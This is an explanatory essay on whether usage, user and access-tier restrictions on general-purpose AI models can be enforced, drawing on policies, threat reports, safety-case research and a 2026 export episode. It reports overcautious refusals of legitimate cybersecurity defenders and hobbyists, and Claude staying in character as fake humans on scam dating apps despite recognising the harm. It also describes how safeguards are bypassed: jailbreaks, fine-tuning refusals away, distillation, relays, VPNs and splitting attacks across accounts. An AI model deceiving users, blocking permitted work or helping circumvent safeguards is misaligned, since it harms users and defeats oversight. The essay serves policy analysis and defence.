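# Whether deployment restrictions on general-purpose AI models can be enforced

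## Deployment restrictions and the safety claims that depend on them

A deployment restriction is a limit that a developer or a government sets on what a released AI model may be used for, who may use it, or which of its features users may switch on. Developers rely on such limits when they argue that a model is safe to release. In doing so, they make a scoped safety claim, the claim that the model is acceptably safe if its use stays within stated limits. Leakage is use outside those limits, whether of the model itself or of a copy of its abilities. An honest scoped claim can still be worth little if leakage is common and nobody stops it.

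Deployment restrictions are hard to enforce mostly because the models are general-purpose, so people can use one system for almost any task that involves text. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet the model could also do some translation, summarising and question answering, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Similarly, a model that can write an email can write a phishing email without anyone adding that ability. Klyman argues in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that it is hard to stop a model from generating particular types of content when it can in principle generate any type.

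A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. Instead of distributing copies, a provider can keep the weights on its own computers and offer access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this hosted access to a keycard for certain rooms of a building. The cardholder can work in those rooms but doesn't get a copy of the building, and the owner can cancel the card.

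Safeguards are technical measures that refuse, block or flag forbidden uses. Developers build some of them into the model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the behaviour of an already trained model. They train the model on improper requests paired with refusals, or have people score its answers and train it towards the ones that score well. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, checks each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it flags.

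Anyone who holds the weights can undo most of these safeguards. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that a user who has downloaded a model can often disable a filter by changing a few lines of code, and can fine-tune the refusals away; one study did so with several Llama models for under $200. A customer who uses the model through an API can do neither without the provider's help. That customer is left with jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a forbidden answer gets past the safeguards, for instance by asking in another language or presenting the request as a scene in a play.

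### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and automated phishing. It published a much smaller version immediately, a medium one in May, a larger one in August and all 1.5 billion weights in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI called this staged release and said it was meant to give people time to study each size before the next came out. The schedule placed no limit on what anyone did with a version already published. It also worked only until someone else built an equivalent model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When the last version came out, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported an experiment in which researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda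 for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, small firms could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing access, which it could not do once it had given a model away. At first, only approved customers had access. OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who its end users would be, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). Because the commercial and safety reasons both favored an API, it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the decision.

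Shevlane named this design "structured access" and set out a theory of it. The developer offers controlled interaction with the model but withholds the information a user would need to recreate it. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what, and controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can leave out the use controls. Shevlane argues against the older practice of publishing some parts and withholding others, because no level of disclosure gives users enough knowledge for the good uses only. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online had the full chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all. In his view, GPT-2's staged release belongs in the same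 category as DialoGPT.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that run the servers. Shevlane grants this and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that the companies apply. Someone would still have to enforce those rules, whoever sets them.

### Limits on uses, on users and on access tiers

A use restriction lists things that nobody may do with a model, or may do only under certain conditions. Developers usually put these restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which becomes binding through terms of service or a licence. For example, the *Usage Policy* for Anthropic's Claude models covers authorised resellers and the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. When Anthropic rewrote the passage on law enforcement in 2025, it kept its restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric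 monitoring, and still allowed back-office work. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the version in force since 12 November 2026 also bars customers from training other models on Claude's answers without permission.

A restriction on users depends on who the customer is, regardless of what they intend to do. Anthropic publishes its list of supported countries and regions separately from its Usage Policy. Since September 2025, eligibility has depended on ownership as well as location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, from using Claude, wherever they operate.

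An access tier is a version or setting of a model, with its own safeguards, that only a defined class of users may use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through verification programmes for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI vetted everyone who wanted to use GPT-3.

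In practice these limits overlap. Shevlane suggests that a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could vet customers and turn away those who want it for that purpose, which enforces a limit on uses through a limit on users. Vetting is attractive because a provider has to infer a use from the text of the requests, and a question about a software flaw reads the same whether the person asking wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Documents can at least help establish who is asking. Tiers are simpler still for the provider, which just has to decide which accounts get which safeguards, but that decision is only as reliable as the identity check behind it.

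### What "enforced" can mean

Enforcing a restriction may mean preventing the forbidden use, detecting it, or punishing and stopping it afterwards. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Prevention means that a forbidden request gets no useful answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also flag harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them to err in that direction.

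Some misuse can be detected only as a pattern across many requests that are each innocent on their own, so the provider needs a record of them. Anthropic therefore began to require 30-day storage of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic that comes through other companies' services. Some customers prefer zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after serving a request, so investigators can't review them later.

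Providers can punish and stop misuse through warnings, reduced access, bans and reports to the police. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA, a US government agency, that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company. This is right, but the groups had already used the models before they were cut off, and a ban closes an account without stopping the person behind it from trying to open another. A ban therefore works only where opening another account is hard. Know-your-customer checks, in which the provider verifies who a customer is before granting access, are meant to make it hard.

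Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks forbidden answers of all kinds. Its stated aim for Fable 5 is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that prevention gives the company time to detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The 2025 ownership rule started from a weaker position. Anthropic introduced it because companies from barred regions were already getting in through subsidiaries abroad, a pattern it had detected but was failing to prevent. The rule prohibited more of those customers, but the announcement mentions no new way of finding out who owns them.

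### The argument behind a scoped safety claim

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this practice to AI and asks developers to state the scope of each case: how people will access the model, which later changes the case covers, how long it stays valid, what it assumes, and which uses it excludes. A footnote adds that the case may also need to explain how the developer will prevent the excluded uses. For a general-purpose model, preventing them is most of the problem.

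1. The developer tested the model within the stated scope, with the stated safeguards on, and found it acceptably safe there.
2. Actual use stays within that scope.
3. When someone breaches the scope, the developer notices and reverses the breach before serious harm follows.

Together, these premises imply that the model is acceptably safe as deployed. The premise about noticing and reversing breaches covers any use outside the scope, and would be unnecessary if there were none.

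Suppose a developer offers a model to hospitals for summarising patients' notes. Testers carefully check the model's summaries of 5,000 notes and correctly conclude that none is dangerous. Meanwhile, a contractor at one hospital uses the same login to write malicious software. The testers cannot learn from the summaries how likely this was or how long the developer will take to notice, however many they check. They could also test the model on malicious software, which would usefully show how bad a breach might get, but not whether breaches happen. A sound test therefore supports premise 1 but not the other two premises.

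The Fable 5 launch is similar. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, in runs where nobody tried to get around them. This result applies to the model and classifiers together, so it does not carry over to Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. More than 1,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. These tests come closer to addressing premise 2 because they measure how hard it is for a user to get forbidden help from Fable, but they provide no information about who might be using a Mythos customer's password.

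A safety argument need not depend on deployment restrictions if it rests on the model's being too weak to do the harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability case and distinguishes it from a control case, which rests on measures taken to contain a model that is strong enough. If a model cannot help with a cyberattack at all, it hardly matters who gets hold of it, at least until somebody trains it further. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument as the natural one for the systems of the day. But Anthropic's position in 2026 is that its Mythos-class models present significant risks without safeguards, and safety arguments for such models have to depend substantially on the premises about use and about breaches.

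Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what supporting those premises would involve. Their hypothetical developer must separately defend the claims that its evaluations do not overstate how well the safeguards work, that the safeguards stay in place and effective for as long as the model is available, and that it will correct the deployment within a set time of seeing risk climb towards the limit. They set that time at one month, which they say is an arbitrary placeholder. They do not assume perfect compliance. They estimate how much effort a breach takes and whether that is enough to deter people, which requires figures for leakage. The case deliberately covers only an assistant behind an API and a novice attacker with less than $30,000. It excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

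Buhl and colleagues observe that nobody can assess every risk of a model open to all uses, and that developers may have to make their safety cases for specific applications instead. A claim limited to summarising patients' notes is far easier to test than a claim about everything the model can do, but it depends on keeping users within that limit. The narrower limit is also much easier to breach, because almost anything else a user might type falls outside it.

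To show that a model is being used within its permitted scope, a developer must monitor how people use it. After running its API for two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, so tests designed around those fears may miss actual misuse. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising the safety case after release, for example by checking whether refusals succeed as often in actual use as the safety case estimated.

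### Routes of leakage

People can use a model outside its permitted scope in many ways, which differ most in how much control the developer can regain. A legitimate customer can use the model for a forbidden purpose, with or without a jailbreak. A barred company can sign up through a subsidiary, and a thief can take over somebody else's account. A relay, which is a service that pools accounts and resells access, can hide the real users from the provider. If another company's cloud serves the model, the developer may depend on that company to detect a breach or act on it, and a government customer may refuse the developer's terms. In all these cases the model is still on a computer that the developer or a partner controls, and someone can close the account. Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, gives the copier a separate model with much of the original's ability and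 perhaps none of its safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, sometimes through the provider's own service. The weights can also be stolen or leaked, or the developer may publish them, and closing an account then no longer cuts off access.

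## Restricting what a model may be used for

In the simplest form of leakage, a customer with a valid account uses the model for something the developer has forbidden. To stop this, the developer needs a written rule, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty.

### From written rule to account ban

Klyman compared the acceptable use policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models, six. Twenty-six of the developers prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven prohibited weapons content. Developers that publish their model weights had slightly longer lists on average than those that don't. One explanation Klyman offers is that developers lose little by adding prohibitions they can't enforce,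 so the length of a policy is a poor guide to its effect.

The rules apply to users, but developers enforce them largely through refusal training and classifiers, which can only approximate the policy. A model may refuse a permitted request or answer a forbidden one, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. After a flagged cybersecurity request, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, switches the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, and keeps it there until the user switches back, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026).

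The provider can also act after the answer has gone out. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated systems flag suspicious content and staff may then examine it. The penalty depends on the severity of the breach and whether the user has done it before, and users can appeal. OpenAI usually warns individual users or blocks the answer, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Reviews across many sessions depend on stored records, and if the customer reaches the model through another company's cloud, that company may hold them.

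OpenAI used to review each application before launch. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Developers could lie when registering, but OpenAI now has to work out from the traffic what honest ones would previously have told it in advance. It has kept or restored prior approval for a few kinds of customer, including services that give third parties direct access to its models.

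### What the enforcement figures count

In 2024 there was little public information about enforcement. Klyman reports that ten of 14 developers who supplied transparency reports to researchers disclosed some general details about enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on generative AI.

Anthropic now reports every six months how many accounts it has banned. The total was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and fell to 690,000 in the next report. It then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, the latest figure in *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026).

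It is hard to say which kinds of bans account for the almost eightfold rise in six months, because Anthropic does not break the total down by reason. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic also bans accounts created in unsupported countries and accounts that break other terms of service. Many of the 11.4 million may be throwaway accounts that resellers opened in bulk. The closest thing to a count of bans for forbidden uses is Anthropic's separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which may not include every account banned for that reason.

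Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. Six months earlier the proportion was about 3%. Either the bans had become less accurate or the reviewers had become more lenient. Most banned users never appeal, and someone who runs fake accounts has little reason to, so the error rate across all bans could be much lower than 11%.

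Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe particular operations in detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fraudulent dating apps. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. Such reports are good evidence that enforcement happens, but they don't show what share of forbidden use the companies catch, because nobody knows how much goes undetected.

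### Inferring a purpose from text

A few restrictions cover material that no one may possess for any reason. Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 were based on a hash match, meaning that an uploaded file had the same digital fingerprint as a known abuse image. A provider that finds such a file does not need to know what the user plans to do with it.

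Most use restrictions are harder to apply because they depend on the user's purpose, and the provider sees mainly text. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers from looking for vulnerabilities in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, but permits the same work with it. The authorisation is an agreement between the customer and the owner, and nothing in a prompt can prove that it exists.

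*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to such requests. It tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the prompts came from legitimate defenders. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% of requests about the analysis of malicious software. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

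The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated that they were authorised and 11.6% of those without such a statement. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave the statement out, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to account for much of the difference. There is a reason to distrust such a statement, since an attacker can type it too. The models are now old, and current rates may be quite different. The study also contains no prompts from attackers, so it doesn't show whether the refusals improved security.

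Researchers have proposed two opposing ways to improve on this. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about what the user intends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead recommends judging the technical content of the request, because malicious users can hide their intentions. The second approach is easier to apply consistently, but it abandons the policy's distinction between users who have the owner's permission and users who don't, since both get the same answer to the same request. Better reasoning about intent would help when the conversation contains real clues, but a model still can't tell whether the user has permission if nothing in the conversation shows it. This is one reason developers now verify some security professionals separately and give them looser settings.

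Biology raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and then a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could have designed paralysing agents. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that nobody can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that a classifier alone therefore can't permit the benefits while preventing the harm.

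### Projects divided into innocent parts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked it for help with cover letters and interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so the provider would have had to compare many conversations to notice the fraud.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that does this. The researchers divided difficult hacking tasks among AI agents working in separate user accounts, so that each transcript looked harmless on its own. Their monitor, which tracks activity across accounts, caught the misuse 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitors did, with negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. The attacker still gets some of the work done before the monitor detects it. A monitor of this kind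 also covers only one provider's traffic, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that people who run such operations may use different companies' models at different stages.

A transcript can reveal little about how a model is being used, as the dating apps in Anthropic's report show. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to continue the conversation. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make video calls, and a third model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed that the user was paying or that the app had promised a human being. In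 a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning recognized the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

Investigators often learn a user's purpose from an outside tip or from the user's other requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people in China who used ChatGPT to write short social media comments against American data centres, and for chores such as extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. They also asked it to polish internal work reports, which described how they built convincing fake accounts and kept them from being detected. OpenAI would have had much less evidence of their purpose if they had written those reports without ChatGPT.

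### Medical and legal advice, and the off-label comparison

A general assistant will discuss a rash or an eviction notice with anyone, but developers try to keep it from acting as a doctor or lawyer. In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The models went on answering medical and legal questions as before, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies*, which reads the change as an attempt to limit liability. The change hardly seems to limit use if the product still did what the terms excluded. In the version in force since 20 November 2026, the clause on licensed advice is narrower and covers people who build or offer AI tools that advise others, which is closer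 to something OpenAI might enforce.

Anthropic's rule covers anyone who uses Claude to produce, for example, a diagnosis or advice on a particular lawsuit. A qualified person must review the result before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. A general explanation of how a treatment works needs no review. The review takes place in a clinic or law office after the text has left Anthropic's computers, and a clinic that ignores the rule could send the same prompts as one that follows it.

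A developer's safety test doesn't bind the people who use the model, just as a drug's approval doesn't bind the doctors who prescribe it. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions, based on evidence about those conditions. The approval restricts how the manufacturer may promote the drug, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing. Propranolol, for instance, is approved for high blood pressure, and doctors also prescribe it for stage fright.

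In principle, AI developers have more control over use than drug companies do, because their terms bind the user and they can cut off an account. But medicine tolerates off-label use because a prescriber is accountable for it. The prescriber has examined the patient, can lose their licence and leaves a record at the pharmacy. A chatbot user may have no relevant training, and malicious use harms people who never agreed to it. Anthropic's requirement of a qualified reviewer is an attempt to add similar accountability, but it relies on customers to appoint the reviewer.

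### What strictness costs

A provider that can't tell good purposes from bad ones can still block the whole subject. Klyman lists some of those this harms, including charities that give drug users safety advice and researchers who risk losing their accounts when they test models for weaknesses. More than 350 researchers and advocates have signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

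In November 2026, use restrictions hindered hobbyists who reverse engineer their own devices. Reverse engineering means working out how a program or device functions without its source code. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this easy for owners of ordinary gadgets, who used Claude Code or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, to remove surveillance advertising from their televisions or revive devices that the manufacturer had abandoned. The models then began refusing such requests. Some Codex users received warnings or restrictions, and one who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban for "cyber abuse", according to Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*. On OpenAI's forum, sergeykomlev, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, asked for warnings that would let legitimate developers learn what they had done wrong.

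Koebler sees large AI companies protecting other large companies from their customers. A related dispute gives this some support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions to stop it recreating specific existing games, because its policy forbids infringing intellectual property. That restriction was deliberate, but an imprecise classifier seems the likelier explanation for the blocks on reverse engineering in general. KIberblick found no official ban at either company, only classifiers that react to the analysis of compiled programs, which attackers also do. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. Anthropic's policy also permits security research on systems the user owns, which seems to cover at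 least some work on one's own television.

Some of these users told Koebler that they were moving to models without such guardrails, and Koebler expects the hobby to continue on open-weight models that people run themselves. If so, the providers can no longer monitor these users, including the few who intended something worse.

### Whether imperfect filters still help

Determined people get around safeguards to obtain forbidden answers, and Klyman concludes that even developers who keep their weights private probably can't enforce their policies in many cases. These developers reply that a filter is worth having if it makes misuse slower, more expensive or less effective.

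In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work on making viruses more dangerous, and all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. The classifiers seem to have kept Anthropic's best models out of the project, though they did not stop it. Another case is less encouraging. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Claude nevertheless gave editorial help with later papers from the same research.

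The record on hacking also partly fits the developers' argument. Every cyber operation in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards or a restricted set of customers. But Fable had been on sale for only about three months, and Anthropic could not count anyone who evaded detection. Anthropic also describes individuals and small groups using the less protected models to run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. In October 2025 OpenAI could still say that attackers were using its models to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from them, but a large enough gain in speed can be dangerous by itself.

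How much a filter hinders misuse depends on how good the best unfiltered model is. The bird flu researcher lost a good deal by falling back on Haiku 4.5, but someone who can fall back on a model nearly as good loses little, and the cheap models keep improving. Bans have a similar weakness, since banned users can return. A probably Russian influence operation did so after OpenAI had disrupted it, according to OpenAI's 2025 report. Restrictions are therefore most likely to deter ordinary customers and opportunists, who give up early, and businesses, which Klyman expects to obey the terms for fear of legal trouble. They are least likely to deter the patient, well-funded groups that make up most of the threat reports.

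## Restricting access by nationality, region or age

Providers can only partly enforce restrictions by nationality, location or age, because every method of linking an account to a person is incomplete. These restrictions look easier to enforce than restrictions on what people do with a model because a provider can ask for proof of all three.

### What a provider can learn about a user

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth and a country at sign-up, but anyone who expects to be excluded can give false answers.

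Every request arrives from an IP address, a number that usually indicates which country the connection comes from. A virtual private network (VPN) passes the traffic through a computer somewhere else, so the AI provider sees that computer's address instead. According to The Decoder, people in China can still reach Claude and ChatGPT this way despite the official block. Even when an IP address gives the user's true location, it doesn't prove their citizenship or age.

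A payment card shows the country of the bank that issued it, and this is harder to fake than a typed address. However, banks issue cards to foreign residents, teenagers can pay with a parent's card, and people on free plans don't pay.

Identity documents are the strongest evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which the user photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, an outside company, runs the check. It establishes a person's name and age fairly well, but often not their citizenship. As Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out, driver's licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get them. Passports do show it, but many Americans don't have one. A foreign passport doesn't prove that a user is foreign under US export rules,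 because those rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign.

A provider can also estimate a trait from how somebody uses the service, as OpenAI does for age. Users do not have to do anything, but the provider gets only a probability that they have the trait.

### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned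 of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day and left its other models running. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic had introduced document checks in April, but only for some users, while its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

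Many of those people had no direct relationship with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, notes that requests also come from companies' internal tools and from autonomous agents. Anthropic might know which company sent such a request but not which employee caused it, so the customer company would have had to sort its employees by citizenship itself. Another law firm's note, Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, observes that global firms might have to use citizenship instead of role to decide which staff could use which tools.

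The threat of penalties also pushed Anthropic towards a total shutdown. According to the Miami Herald, the letter threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had let in one foreigner by mistake, but it could shut out millions of Americans without breaching the order.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rule fits a chatbot, because the user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. The department might reply that a foreign company could copy the model by collecting enough of its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*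 (2026) adds that the department had published three opinions since 2009 treating remote access to cloud software as outside export control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Three days later the department partly relented, though Fable remained unavailable. A second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

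On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

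### A ban on everyone or on no one

The shutdown and the letter that followed suggest that a restriction on a trait the provider can't verify will block everyone or no one, unless it is replaced with a restriction that is easier to check. On 12 June, the restriction on nationality became a ban on everyone. In the letter of 26 June, the department replaced nationality with membership of a listed organisation, so a French engineer at a listed company could use Mythos but an American at an unlisted one could not. Membership is much easier to check than nationality because the organisation knows who works for it.

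The final settlement replaced the restriction by nationality with a restriction on use that applies to everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. The change made sense if the government's concern was the jailbreak, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

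The shutdown probably kept little from foreign attackers. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

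A total ban was the natural response because the law punished wrongly granting access but not wrongly denying it, and Anthropic had no time to build a way to check users. A provider that has more time and can tolerate some mistakes can rely on an imperfect sign of a user's nationality, region or age and accept a partial ban. Developers do this for restrictions on China and restrictions by age.

### China and Chinese-owned companies

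Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products in China. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a rule that also excludes companies abroad that are majority Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly. According to The Decoder, the rule also covers customers who use Claude through another company's cloud.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It said they might use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military, or distil it to improve their own models. Anthropic also said in the announcement that they could then compete with American technology companies, so the rule suits it commercially. But the rule also reduces its revenue, by an amount an executive put in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic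 blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

A company's ownership is hard to determine from its account. Suppose a software company in Singapore belongs to a holding company, and a firm in Beijing owns 60% of the holding company. The Singapore company falls under Anthropic's ban, but its staff connect from Singapore and pay with a Singaporean card, just as a locally owned company's staff would. Checking their passports wouldn't help, since the rule concerns who owns the company. Anthropic would need company records, and some countries don't publish who ultimately owns a firm.

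The exclusion still has some effect. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), it spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. This suggests that many people chose a local alternative instead of evading the block. Others use VPNs, foreign subsidiaries or relays. As with use restrictions, well-funded groups are the hardest to deter, since an intelligence service or a rival AI developer can afford to set up a company abroad. The regional ban is therefore a weaker safeguard against state-backed users than the number of people it turns away would suggest.

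Nationality restrictions are hard to apply even when a model has few customers. Semafor reported that the US government worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Deciding which partners are too closely linked requires judgement, whereas a limit on the percentage of ownership gives a definite test.

### Age limits

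A service can apply an age limit by blocking minors entirely or by letting them in with safer default settings. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) explains that minors may have less reason to evade the second kind of limit if the defaults don't make the service worse for them.

Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. In December 2025 it announced that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo. It also relies on app stores, which must verify ages in some US states and pass the result on to developers. Anthropic can't correct a store's mistake about a user's age, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Users have to ask Apple, Google or the parent who set up the account to correct it.

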